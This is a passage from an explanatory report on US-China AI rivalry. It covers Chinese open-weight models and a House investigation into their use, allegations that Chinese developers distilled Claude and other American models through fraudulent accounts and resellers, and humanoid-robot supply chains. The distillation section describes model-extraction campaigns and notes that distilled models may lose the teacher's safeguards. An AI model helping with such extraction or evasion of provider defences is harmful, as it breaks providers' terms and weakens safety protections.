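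Open weights also help a company that is short of chips. Serving a model to millions of people takes a lot of computing power, and with open weights the users or their cloud providers supply it. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes Beijing's support for open weights as a deliberate response to the chip shortage. Releasing the weights also gives Chinese chipmakers a well-known model to optimise their products for.

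Publishing also helps companies recruit. Many researchers want their peers to read and use their work, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that openness earns a company respect and attracts talent. This matters more as top researchers have more reason to choose a Chinese employer. 80,000 Hours reports that more than half of the world's best AI researchers took their first degrees in China, and a growing number now stay there to work.

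China's government encourages open-source AI, but it did not start the practice. Alibaba and DeepSeek were publishing weights in 2023, two years before the government told officials to support open-source work under its AI Plus initiative. The political argument for open source has since become more ambitious. The House committees quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who want to combine "low-cost technology exports" with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", so that foreigners come to depend on Chinese technology.

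The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that cheap open models have a further advantage. As they spread through Chinese factories, warehouses and robots, they generate data that helps developers improve the next model. This works better inside China than outside it, because a developer gets no data from an American company that runs the developer's model privately.

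Releasing open weights is a poor way to make money. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours. Zhipu had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, although investors valued it at about $65 billion in July 2026. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* finds that Chinese developers are trying several ways to make money from free users, and says that not all of them are likely to last.

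Some companies already release their models on less generous terms. Moonshot released Kimi K3 under its own custom licence, and the House committees report that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement. Beijing may also restrict releases. Cheung and Wang expect a tiered system in which basic models are released freely, frontier models undergo a security review, and the most sensitive models are limited to domestic use. Developers could withhold their next model from foreigners, but they can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

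### The House investigation

On November 20, 2026, the House committees on China and homeland security published the results of a seven-month inquiry into American companies' use of Chinese models. In its web page title, the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) accuses China of trying to get American companies "addicted". The committees chose three companies as examples: the rental platform Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor.

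According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the investigators found that Airbnb uses customised Qwen models for an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and for summaries of about 250,000 support cases and calls. They also found that Anysphere built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a Moonshot model, which became public only after an independent developer identified it, and that DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and serving.

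Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads over the past year on the main website for sharing open models. In the latest independent ranking that the committees consulted, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. The committees conclude that the United States has no open-weight model that matches the Chinese ones on price and performance.

The evidence that American companies use Chinese models is strong, but the evidence that they depend on them is weaker. DoorDash estimated that it would need up to six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, but said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. Airbnb and DoorDash also told the committees that they had paid no Chinese developer. Download counts are a rough measure of use, because one company may download a model repeatedly for tests while another downloads it once and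 serves millions of people.

The committees compare the situation with Huawei's telecoms equipment, which small American phone companies bought because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. AI models are harder to trace than equipment, since a company can adapt a model, rename it and build it into another product. But replacing a model usually means changing software rather than visiting thousands of phone masts. A Chinese supplier also can't cut off a model that runs on its customer's own servers, so open weights give Beijing much less leverage than rare earths do.

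The security risk is harder to dismiss. The committees acknowledge in IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) that running a model in the United States greatly reduces the danger of sending data to China. But it doesn't remove faults that the developer trained into the model, deliberately or not. The committees cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the request mentioned politically sensitive subjects. They also describe recent break-ins at several South Korean financial institutions by an attacker who reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Restrictions on American businesses would do little to prevent such misuse, because foreign criminals could still download the weights.

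### The argument over a ban

Defenders of open models had been preparing for restrictions since Kimi K3 appeared. The investor Bill Gurley argued that a licensing system for open models would betray the free-market principles behind American innovation. *China blows past America on AI* (2026), an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, warned that limits on open models could stop American companies from catching up. That risk is greatest if Congress restricts all open weights, because the rules would then apply to the American developers who are supposed to provide the alternative to Chinese models.

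Huang said that American companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models that cost less than American ones. His company would benefit, since a business that runs its own model needs chips. Smaller firms also have an interest, because many of them use Chinese models for their relatively low price. Without them, these firms would have to pay more or accept worse models. In July, the House Homeland Security Committee acknowledged that companies might choose Chinese models for their abilities, lower cost and flexibility.

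Security analysts disagree about how far the US should go to counter Chinese AI. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) calls advanced Chinese AI a serious and growing threat to national security and identifies at least seven Chinese developers with formidable models. Yet a later CNAS article (2026) opposes both banning Chinese models and ignoring their risks. It recommends that government and industry gather better evidence while Washington acts directly to weaken China's AI developers. Fedasiuk would leave open-source software alone but punish companies that commit fraud to extract American technology. He also notes that many software engineers now rely on Chinese models.

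Federal restrictions are still narrow. The Department of Homeland Security has excluded DeepSeek's technology from civilian agencies' systems, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Zhipu is on the Entity List, but that doesn't prevent Americans from downloading its models. Private American companies can run Qwen, Kimi or GLM on their own servers.

The committees want to extend the federal ban to all Chinese-developed models, with a few waivers, and to government contractors. They would also keep the models out of the most sensitive functions of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, and bar the use of federal cybersecurity grants to buy them. Other proposals in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) include a national programme to build American open-weight models and a list of the AI components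 in each product, which would show buyers where a model came from.

These recommendations are not legally binding, and they don't include a general ban on private use. A source at a leading Chinese developer told Nikkei Asia that Congress might go further and make it illegal to download or deploy the models. Such a law could deter large companies, which have lawyers and auditors. It would be much harder to enforce against individuals, because copies of the weights are already on computers around the world.

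## The dispute over distilling American models

Chinese developers train some of their models partly on answers from American models, a technique called distillation. It is standard in the industry, including at American companies. Anthropic and OpenAI object that Chinese competitors collected the answers covertly and broke their terms of service, and officials in Washington call this theft. American companies could widen their lead by guarding their outputs better if Chinese models owe most of their ability to distillation, but control of chips matters more if distillation explains only a little of it.

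### How distillation works

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, then at Google, named the technique distillation in 2015. They wanted to train a small, cheap model (the student) to behave like a large one (the teacher).

A language model gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Suppose the teacher reads "The patient has a" and gives "fever" 60%, "cough" 30% and "rash" 10%. In the original method, the student sees all of these probabilities and adjusts its weights to reduce its loss, added up over every possible word:

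loss = −Σ (teacher's probability × natural logarithm of student's probability)

If the student assigns the three words probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%, its loss is 0.97. Its loss falls to the minimum, 0.90, only if it matches the teacher exactly. A single example therefore teaches the student both the most likely word and how likely the alternatives are.

Customers of a paid service normally receive only text, sometimes with the probabilities of a few likely words. If the text contains only the answer "fever", the student is trained as if the teacher had given that word a probability of 100%. The student's developer would have to ask the same question many times to discover that the teacher sometimes answers "cough".

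A model's text output can still teach another model a lot. The student model can learn from worked solutions how to break a problem into steps, and from records of programming sessions when to run a test. Helen Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that developers like such methods because they produce large volumes of training data automatically. A developer can also use the stronger model to grade the student's answers, then reinforce the ones that score well.

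Neither method copies the teacher's weights, so the student needs broad training of its own first, and it may fail on tasks that the examples didn't cover. American developers also hide much of the reasoning their models write before answering, so a student trained on the final answers misses many of the steps. The teacher's safeguards may not carry over, since a student is unlikely to learn to refuse requests if its training examples contain no refusals.

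### The American companies' allegations

OpenAI began raising concerns privately soon after DeepSeek released R1. In a February 2026 memo to the House committee on China, it accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models, according to the Taipei Times (2026).

Eleven days later, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). In June it told two senators that people linked to Alibaba had used almost 25,000 accounts, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers seven Chinese developers. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) lists them as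 Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu, Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax, and gives several of the counts below.

| Anthropic's statement | Company | Period | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | MiniMax | Not given | Over 13 million |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | Not given | Over 3.4 million |
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | Not given | Over 150,000 |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | April 22 to June 5 | Over 28.8 million |
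| September 2026 | Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| September 2026 | Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| September 2026 | Zhipu | June to July | Over 3.4 million |

The two Alibaba counts overlap in time, so they can't be added together.

Anthropic also says that Moonshot secretly passed its customers' requests to Claude and presented the replies as coming from its Kimi models, about 300,000 times in ten days. It accuses DeepSeek and Xiaomi of feeding users' conversations to Claude too. Some of the conversations contained names, email addresses and company data. If the accusation is true, those customers have a privacy complaint even if distillation is lawful.

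All these counts come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and has long supported chip controls. It says it traced the accounts through internet addresses, payment methods and other records, but outsiders can't check those records. Attribution is also difficult because Chinese companies reach Claude through resellers that mix many customers' requests. Anthropic found that some accounts it linked to Alibaba had carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. An exchange may be one line or a long programming session, and the totals don't show how many exchanges the developers used for training.

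Google and xAI have also accused Chinese companies of distilling their models, Mahmood told the House committee on China in written testimony. On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made similar accusations against StepFun and five developers named in Anthropic's report. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that the agencies thought Beijing probably knew about the campaigns, which they dated back to at least late 2024.

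After Kimi K3 appeared, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of building a platform to copy Fable, Anthropic's most advanced generally available model. Anthropic's September report gives this claim little support. It describes campaigns against the company's less advanced Opus models and mentions only one distillation case involving Fable or the related Mythos models. Infobae's summary suggests that this was an attempt by Zhipu, which gave up because Fable's defences were too strong. The White House may have had other evidence.

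### The Reuters review

Reuters journalists reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that distillation had spread from university experiments into mainstream industrial use. Chinese companies had written software to automate it, and specialist workers prepared the training material. Reuters published the findings in November 2026, and The Straits Times carried the report as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

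Some researchers described their methods openly. In November 2024 a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. The team then used these examples to further train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. Alibaba researchers reported in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models.

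Reuters also found that Beijing encourages distillation. Eight government agencies supported it in a January 2026 policy package on AI in manufacturing, because factories need small models that are cheap to run. But the government documents contain no instruction to distil American models, and a factory could equally use a model distilled from a Chinese one.

The review is good evidence that the practice is widespread and that many Chinese researchers saw no need to hide it. But it can't show how much of the leading Chinese models' capability came from the practice. Journalists chose the documents rather than sampling them at random, and a company running a covert campaign would be unlikely to describe it in a patent. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other companies' breakthroughs.

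### China's position and the Chengdu meetings

US Commerce Department officials warned Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July 2026 that collecting American models' outputs could in some cases amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. According to an American official, they said they were open to acting against real theft but made no concrete commitments. No Chinese account of the exchange has appeared, and China's internet regulator didn't answer Reuters' questions.

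The Chinese officials were right that distillation is a standard technique. Anthropic acknowledges that leading developers routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions, and the three American security agencies also call distillation legitimate. But the complaint is about taking a competitor's outputs against its wishes.

Critics reply that the American companies also took other people's work. They trained their models on books and websites, often without asking the owners. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. That history weakens the companies' moral case, though it doesn't excuse a competitor's use of false accounts.

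Beijing doesn't seem to accept every form of distillation. One person told Reuters that Chinese developers had asked their industry regulator where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection begins. The Chinese embassy in Washington has publicly denied the accusations and said that Beijing "attaches great importance" to protecting intellectual property, TechRadar reports.

### How much of China's progress it explains

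The American security agencies call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' development strategy, according to CyberScoop. An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, and the House committees drew a similar conclusion in November. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

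Fedasiuk is closer to the second view. He points out that Moonshot developed its own method for coordinating many AI agents on a task, and he expects that ending distillation attacks would slow Chinese progress but not stop it. Just Security cites a more cautious judgement from the Brookings Institution that large-scale distillation may partly explain how Chinese developers get close to the frontier with far less computing power.

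A rough calculation suggests where distillation could matter most. Alibaba says it trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens, or word fragments. If each of the 151 million exchanges in Anthropic's largest count supplied 2,000 tokens, which is only an assumption, the total would be:

151 million × 2,000 = 302 billion tokens

That is less than 1% of Qwen3's training text. But developers need far fewer examples to refine a model after its initial training. DeepSeek used about 800,000 written examples in one such stage for R1, and 151 million is almost 190 times that. Distilled data could therefore supply much of the refinement but very little of the initial training. This is why Kyle Chan predicted that safeguards would slow intermediate releases first.

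Zhipu's recent releases only partly fit that prediction. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that, according to one source who spoke to Reuters, increasingly effective safeguards had helped delay GLM-5.5, a new flagship with roughly 3 trillion parameters. But on November 23 Zhipu still released GLM-5.4, an intermediate model built on an existing one with 750 billion parameters. A shortage of rented chips may also have contributed to the flagship's delay, so the delay can't show how much Zhipu depended on the outputs of American models.

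Traces of an American model in a Chinese one are weak evidence too. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. Some traces can get there by accident, because the web is full of chatbot-written text. DeepSeek told reviewers for the journal *Nature* in 2025 that it hadn't copied OpenAI's reasoning examples to train R1, but acknowledged that its base model had absorbed AI-generated text from the web. Moonshot has credited Kimi K3's gains to changes in the model's architecture and denied that they came from distillation, Lin reports.

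Distillation is probably a substantial part of the reason Chinese developers add new skills to their models so quickly, but it contributes much less to building the models themselves. The public evidence does not support the claim that it is the "core" of their strategy.

### Whether the law covers it

No American law forbids distillation as such, so the accusation of theft depends on how a developer obtained the outputs. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict using outputs to train competing models, and Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China. A customer who ignores these terms breaches a contract. But a developer that buys saved conversations from a reseller may never have agreed to the terms, and an American company that won damages would struggle to collect them in China.

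Copyright offers less protection. American law requires a human author, and courts have refused copyright for works that a machine produced alone. The companies' terms also generally give customers whatever rights exist in the output.

Trade-secret law is more likely to protect a model's hidden reasoning than its ordinary answers. A company can't easily claim that answers it sells to millions of customers are secret, and American law allows reverse engineering. But developers try to keep hidden reasoning from customers, and the law treats misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals court held that using a bot to copy insurance quotes in bulk could be improper, even though anyone could look up a single quote. An AI company could argue that millions of automated queries are similar. A defendant could answer that the quotes came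 from an existing database, while a model generates a new answer each time.

Fraud is the clearest offence. Anthropic says the resellers used stolen credit cards and login credentials, which is a crime whatever the buyer does with the answers. Fedasiuk wants Washington to punish this fraud, but he doubts that anyone could enforce a ban on distillation itself, because any customer can turn a model's answers into training data.

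### Safeguards and sanctions

American companies have done more than the government so far. They look for unusual patterns of use, check customers' identities more carefully and share information about suspicious accounts. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic limited users' ability to alter earlier parts of a conversation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that stopping distillation is ultimately "a technical question", according to Semafor. But safeguards can't recover conversations that resellers have already saved and sold. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes such purchases as harder to stop than direct attacks.

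The US government has mostly issued warnings. In April 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), Kratsios accused foreign organisations, mainly in China, of copying American models on an industrial scale. He conceded that the copies don't match the originals' full capabilities. He proposed sharing intelligence with American companies and finding ways to hold the foreign organisations accountable. The State Department told its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments. On July 23 Bessent repeated his threat of sanctions and wrote that Entity List designations would also be "on the table" when distillation amounted to theft.

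Zhou reports that by mid-October the government had not put any company on the Entity List over distillation. When Reuters asked about its policy on November 17, the Commerce Department referred to officials' earlier statements, including Bessent's threat. Three days later, the House committees were still urging the government to penalize the companies responsible.

A listing might not deter them much. Zhipu was already on the list when, according to Anthropic, it obtained millions of answers from Claude. Treasury sanctions could do more damage, particularly to Alibaba, which has large businesses abroad and needs foreign banks. But sanctions would also endanger the trade truce. Beijing warned in September of countermeasures if Washington tried to constrain Chinese AI models.

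Current export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in Fortune. A bill on distillation is before Congress, but it and the pending export-control bills will lapse in January unless Congress passes them first.

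## Who makes humanoid robots and what they depend on

China trails the United States in AI models, but its companies make most of the world's humanoid robots. They accounted for about 85% of the global market in 2025, according to a Barclays report cited by Fortune (2026). American robot makers rely on Chinese parts, and Chinese robot makers rely on American onboard computers. Most humanoids sold so far work in laboratories, shows and reception areas. Neither country has yet built one that can do a wide range of jobs reliably.

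### The parts of a humanoid

A humanoid typically has 20 to 40 main actuators, the units that move its joints. Tesla's Optimus has 28 in its body and another 50 in the latest version of its hands. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* estimates that actuators make up 40% to 60% of the cost of a humanoid's parts.

An electric motor can be small and light if it spins fast, but then it produces little turning force, or torque. A reducer, or gearbox, trades the speed for torque. Many robots use a strain-wave reducer, in which a flexible toothed cup sits inside a rigid ring with slightly more teeth. The motor turns an oval plug that presses the cup against the ring, and each full turn shifts the cup by the difference in teeth:

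reduction ratio = teeth on the cup ÷ (teeth on the ring − teeth on the cup)

With 200 teeth on the cup and 202 on the ring, the gear ratio is 100 to 1, so the joint turns at a hundredth of the motor's speed with up to 100 times the motor's torque, before losses to friction. Few companies can make these gears precisely enough. McKinsey names Harmonic Drive and Nabtesco, both Japanese, and the Chinese newcomer Leaderdrive.

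Joints that carry heavy loads, such as knees, may use a roller screw instead. The motor turns a screw surrounded by threaded rollers, which convert the rotation into a straight push. McKinsey considers the supply of roller screws even more fragile, because buyers have few suppliers and few substitutes.

A humanoid also needs cameras, balance sensors, encoders that measure the angle of each joint, a battery and an onboard computer. The hands are especially difficult to make because they need many small actuators and pressure sensors. Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, estimates that the hands account for nearly 20% of the cost of parts in Optimus V3, the newest version of Tesla's humanoid.

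### From camera images to movement

Chinese engineers often divide a robot's software into a "cerebellum", which controls balance and movement, and a "brain", which interprets the scene and decides what to do. Developers usually train the cerebellum in a simulator, where thousands of virtual robots practise walking and the program rewards those that stay upright and follow commands. The developers vary the floor's friction and the robot's weight so that the trained model also works on a real robot.

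The trained model reads the robot's sensors and sets a target angle for each joint, often about 50 times a second. A simpler controller works out the torque hundreds or thousands of times a second:

torque = stiffness × (target angle − actual angle) − damping × joint speed

Suppose a knee is 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) short of its target and moving towards it at 0.5 radians a second. With a stiffness of 100 and a damping of 2, the motor applies a torque of 100 × 0.1 − 2 × 0.5 = 9 newton-metres. The torque falls as the knee approaches its target, which limits overshoot.

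Many developers use a vision-language-action model as the robot's brain. It cuts each camera image into patches, turns the patches and an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf" into numbers, and processes them together much as a language model processes text. It then outputs a short series of movements for the arms and fingers. Developers usually start with a model trained on images and text from the web. They then record people operating the robot remotely and adjust the model's weights until its movements resemble the operators'. Some also train a world model, which predicts what the cameras will see after a given movement, so the robot can compare possible actions before it moves.

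The brain is much less mature than the cerebellum. Unitree, a robot maker in Hangzhou, has released both kinds of brain model since mid-2025. But it told investors in its May 2026 prospectus that such models were still being researched and tested worldwide, and that it had not yet put its own general model into its robots on a large scale.

### Who ships how many

Market researchers disagree about what to count. Omdia estimated that about 13,000 humanoid robots were shipped worldwide in 2025. AgiBot, based in Shanghai, accounted for 39% of them, Unitree for 32% and UBTech, based in Shenzhen, for 7%, according to Robotics and Automation News (2026). The American makers Tesla, Figure AI and Agility Robotics shipped about 150 each by Omdia's count, the South China Morning Post reports.

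Unitree (2026) said it had sold and delivered more than 5,500 humanoids to end customers, about 1,300 more than Omdia's share implies. Unitree's figure excludes unfilled orders and wheeled robots. AgiBot's range includes wheeled models, so the two companies' totals may cover different kinds of machine. The Chinese news agency Xinhua later put Chinese shipments alone at 14,400, about 80% of the world total, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). That implies a global total of about 18,000, well above Omdia's.

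Two firms, Counterpoint and the Californian research firm Smart Analytics Global (SAG), have published counts of humanoid robot shipments for 2026. Counterpoint's first-half figures come from The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026), and its third-quarter figures come from ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). SAG's count comes from WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). The third-quarter numbers for each company in the table are calculated from its market share.

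| Maker | First half, Counterpoint | First half, SAG | Third quarter, Counterpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | About 9,700 | 8,400 | About 4,600 |
| Unitree | Over 7,000 | 5,900 | About 4,200 |
| UBTech | – | – | About 3,200 |
| Booster Robotics | – | – | About 850 |
| Galbot | – | – | About 800 |
| World | Over 22,000 | 19,100 | Over 16,000 |

Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 robots in the first nine months, about three times Omdia's figure for all of 2025. According to SAG, Chinese makers had more than 97% of the market in the first half, which leaves fewer than 600 robots for all other countries combined. These figures may understate American production, because a maker that uses robots in its own factories doesn't ship them to a customer. Counterpoint says Tesla wants to make 20,000 Optimus robots a week "in the near future", or about a million a year.

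### Prices and a parts bill

Unitree's humanoids sold for an average of about $85,000 in 2023 and $25,000 in 2025, according to eWeek's *Humanoid Robots Go Public*. Part of the drop came from a shift to smaller robots. Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone* reports that the company sold only five humanoids in 2023, all of the same full-size model. Its best seller is now the smaller G1, which starts at about $16,000. AgiBot had revenue of nearly $300 million in the first half of 2026. Even if all of it came from the 9,700 robots the company shipped, their average price was no more than about $31,000.

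Unitree also makes money on these prices, with a gross margin of about 60%, according to CnTechPost's *Humanoid robots to consolidate China's export dominance, Morgan Stanley says* (2026). If its humanoids earn that company-wide average, a $25,000 robot costs roughly $10,000 to make. Counterpoint estimates that each Optimus V3 costs Tesla more than $60,000. Optimus is larger than the G1 and has more elaborate hands, so cheaper Chinese manufacturing explains only part of the gap.

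A widely repeated Morgan Stanley estimate is meant to isolate the effect of Chinese suppliers on the cost of a humanoid's parts. RoboHorizon's *The Real Humanoid Robot War Is Fought in the Supply Chain* (2026) puts the parts cost of an earlier Optimus at about $46,000 with Chinese suppliers and $131,000 without them. *Humanoid Buy #2* (Trader Joe, 2026), an investment newsletter, attributes almost the same figures to Morgan Stanley. The table divides the $46,000 using McKinsey's cost shares for a typical humanoid, so it is only a rough guide to Optimus.

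| Parts | Typical share of cost | Share of $46,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Actuators | 40–60% | $18,400–27,600 |
| Sensors | 10–20% | $4,600–9,200 |
| Computers and controls | 10–15% | $4,600–6,900 |
| Frame and structure | 5–10% | $2,300–4,600 |
| Battery | 5–10% | $2,300–4,600 |

Avoiding Chinese suppliers adds $85,000 to the cost of a humanoid robot. If actuators accounted for all of that, they would cost four to six times as much as Chinese ones. The premium probably reflects small orders as well as higher wages and material costs. Western suppliers have little reason to build a production line for a few hundred robots, so the premium could shrink if Tesla ordered parts for hundreds of thousands.

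### Who depends on whom

China's advantage in parts comes largely from electric cars, which use similar motors, magnets, bearings and power electronics. McKinsey's *China's humanoid robot edge* puts China's share of production capacity at 90% for the permanent magnets in robot motors, 40% for precision bearings, 40% for encoders and 30% for the boards that drive the motors. Japan and Germany are strong in bearings and encoders, so a company that wants to avoid China can buy those parts there. But Japan and the United States each have only 3% of the capacity for magnets.

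Morgan Stanley's *Humanoids* (2025) found that American companies have few domestic alternatives for screws, reducers, motors or batteries. Most of Tesla's suppliers and critical materials for Optimus are in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Tesla's robotics ambitions rest on the knife-edge of US-China trade relations*. Elon Musk has said that a shortage of magnets, which require export licenses from Beijing, affected Optimus production.

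Chinese makers depend on foreign electronics. Unitree says imports make up about 20% of its materials spending but doesn't list them. Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions and supply chains, tried to identify them from the suppliers named in Unitree's prospectus. One supplier sells computing modules from "certain international" brands, and its online catalogue for these lists only Nvidia's Jetson, a small computer for robots. Another distributes Intel's depth cameras, and a third sells American and European power chips. This evidence is circumstantial, but Nvidia has confirmed that Unitree was an early user of Jetson Thor, Nvidia's newest module.

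Spending shares can also understate a company's dependence on foreign technology. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, told Kharon that Unitree relies on Japanese and German components that its prospectus doesn't mention. He called it "delusional" to judge independence by where a company buys its parts if the key technology comes from abroad.

Current American chip controls don't stop Nvidia from selling Jetson Thor in China. Jetson Thor's total processing performance (TPP) is about 4,140, below the 4,800 limit for chips not designed for data centres. Washington could lower that limit, and Unitree would then have to adapt its software to a Chinese processor. Many Chinese developers also train their robots' movements in Nvidia's Isaac simulators. That software would be easier to replace, because they can download MuJoCo, an open-source simulator from Google DeepMind,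 and keep using it whatever Washington decides.

### Chinese industrial policy

China's industry ministry issued guidelines for humanoid robots in November 2023. It wanted companies to begin mass production by 2025, and the country to have a secure supply chain and an internationally competitive industry by 2027. The guidelines call for breakthroughs in the robots' brain, cerebellum and limbs, which they treat as separate technologies. Chinese companies met the production goal but are still working on the brain.

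China's central, provincial and city governments all fund the humanoid industry. McKinsey cites a $138 billion state venture capital fund, though humanoid makers will have to share it with other AI companies and much of China's high-tech industry. Local governments have also paid for centres where workers guide robots through everyday tasks to produce training data. One in Shanghai opened in January 2025 with room for more than 100 robots. This data is scarce because someone has to record each robot movement, whereas developers can copy text from the web.

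The support attracted more companies than the market needed. In November 2025 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, warned of a bubble. Fortune (2025) reports that the agency was concerned about more than 150 companies making similar robots. Many were start-ups or had come from other industries, according to eWeek's *China Warns Humanoid Robot Firms Over Product Duplication*. SpaceDaily's *China says humanoid robot buzz carries bubble risk* (2025) reports that Goldman Sachs had recently warned of manufacturers adding capacity without orders to fill it.

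Demand has since grown faster than many analysts expected. Morgan Stanley's forecast for Chinese shipments in 2026 rose from 14,000 in January to 50,000 in June, according to a news item from the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026). But the planning agency's concern about crowding still applies. China has more than 140 humanoid makers, and Unitree warned in its prospectus that weaker demand for rented robots could start a price war. Unitree went public on August 19, 2026, and its share price later fell by more than half from its peak. Its profit excluding one-off items fell 19% in the first nine months of the year, though revenue rose 56%, according to Global Times' *Unitree's post-IPO results show strong revenue growth* (2026).

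### What the robots do for pay

Research laboratories and universities provided 73.6% of Unitree's humanoid revenue, eWeek reports, and mostly used the robots to develop software. In 2026 most of the growth has come from service work. AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 robots greeting and guiding visitors at Chimelong theme parks in China by the end of the year. Galbot's robots have moved from trials to daily operation in pharmacies, in a project with the delivery company Meituan. Shop work is difficult because the products keep changing and the robots have to run around the clock.

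Factory work is less advanced. AgiBot's robots load machines and assemble parts for electronics companies, and UBTech expects to ship 5,000 of its Walker S factory robots in 2026. Counterpoint still classes most factory and warehouse deployments as tests, and expects more noticeable growth in the first half of 2027. SAG says industrial and commercial uses make up more than 70% of shipments, but that category also covers work outside factories, such as greeting shoppers.

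Companies publish few figures on how well their robots work. Figure AI said in November 2025 that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours at a BMW factory in South Carolina. That is about one part every 50 seconds, on a single repetitive task. UBTech told the Financial Times in early 2026 that its Walker S2 was 30% to 50% as productive as a human worker, and only at certain jobs such as stacking boxes. A robot that works at half a person's speed could still pay for itself by working two or three shifts a day, but only if it rarely breaks down or needs help.

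Demonstrations are a poor guide to how well robots can do this kind of work. Unitree's robots have performed backflips and group martial arts on Chinese television, and one reached a running speed of 10 metres a second in 2026. These feats show excellent motion control, but the robots follow a rehearsed routine and don't have to handle unfamiliar objects. A person may also be controlling the robot. Tesla's staff remotely assisted the Optimus robots that served drinks at a company event in 2024, and at a student competition in Hangzhou in October 2026 an operator guided a Unitree G1 to grasp an object. Remotely operated robots can do useful paid work, but that work still requires human labour.

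### Factories or software

The case for China rests on its manufacturing. A Chinese robot maker can quickly get a new joint from a nearby supplier, test it and order a better one. Its costs also fall as its sales grow. Sheng Zhong of Morgan Stanley thought in 2025 that American companies had some of the best designs, but that China could catch up once the robots reached mass production. Of the 100 companies Morgan Stanley considers most important to humanoids, 56 are Chinese, according to Sun (2026), although that list focuses on hardware. Robots in daily use can also supply the recordings that developers need to improve the brain.

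But most of the robots sold so far probably produce little of that data. A robot that dances or greets visitors doesn't learn to assemble a gearbox, and a foreign university that buys a G1 doesn't have to share its recordings with Unitree. The company admits that it did little large-scale data collection or factory training before the end of 2025.

Unitree's spending plans support the view that software matters more. Of the 4.2 billion yuan it hoped to raise from investors, it planned to spend 2.02 billion on AI models and 624 million on a new factory. It also warned that widespread use of general-purpose robots will remain uncertain unless the industry makes important advances in these models. American companies have far more computing power for training such models, and Unitree's research budget for the first nine months of 2026 was only about $37 million.

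A lead in robot software would matter most if its owner could keep it. If one American company built a model that could learn most manual jobs and kept it private, the company could use it in robots from any supplier that Washington and Beijing allowed, and expensive parts would matter less. If several developers built such models within months of each other, or one published its weights, customers would choose the cheapest reliable robot body, which would probably be Chinese. The second outcome looks more likely, because Chinese developers have stayed within months of American ones in language models and often publish their weights. But robot models need data that can't be downloaded from the web, so progress in language models may be a poor guide to how quickly a rival could catch up.

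## Humanoid robots as a national security question

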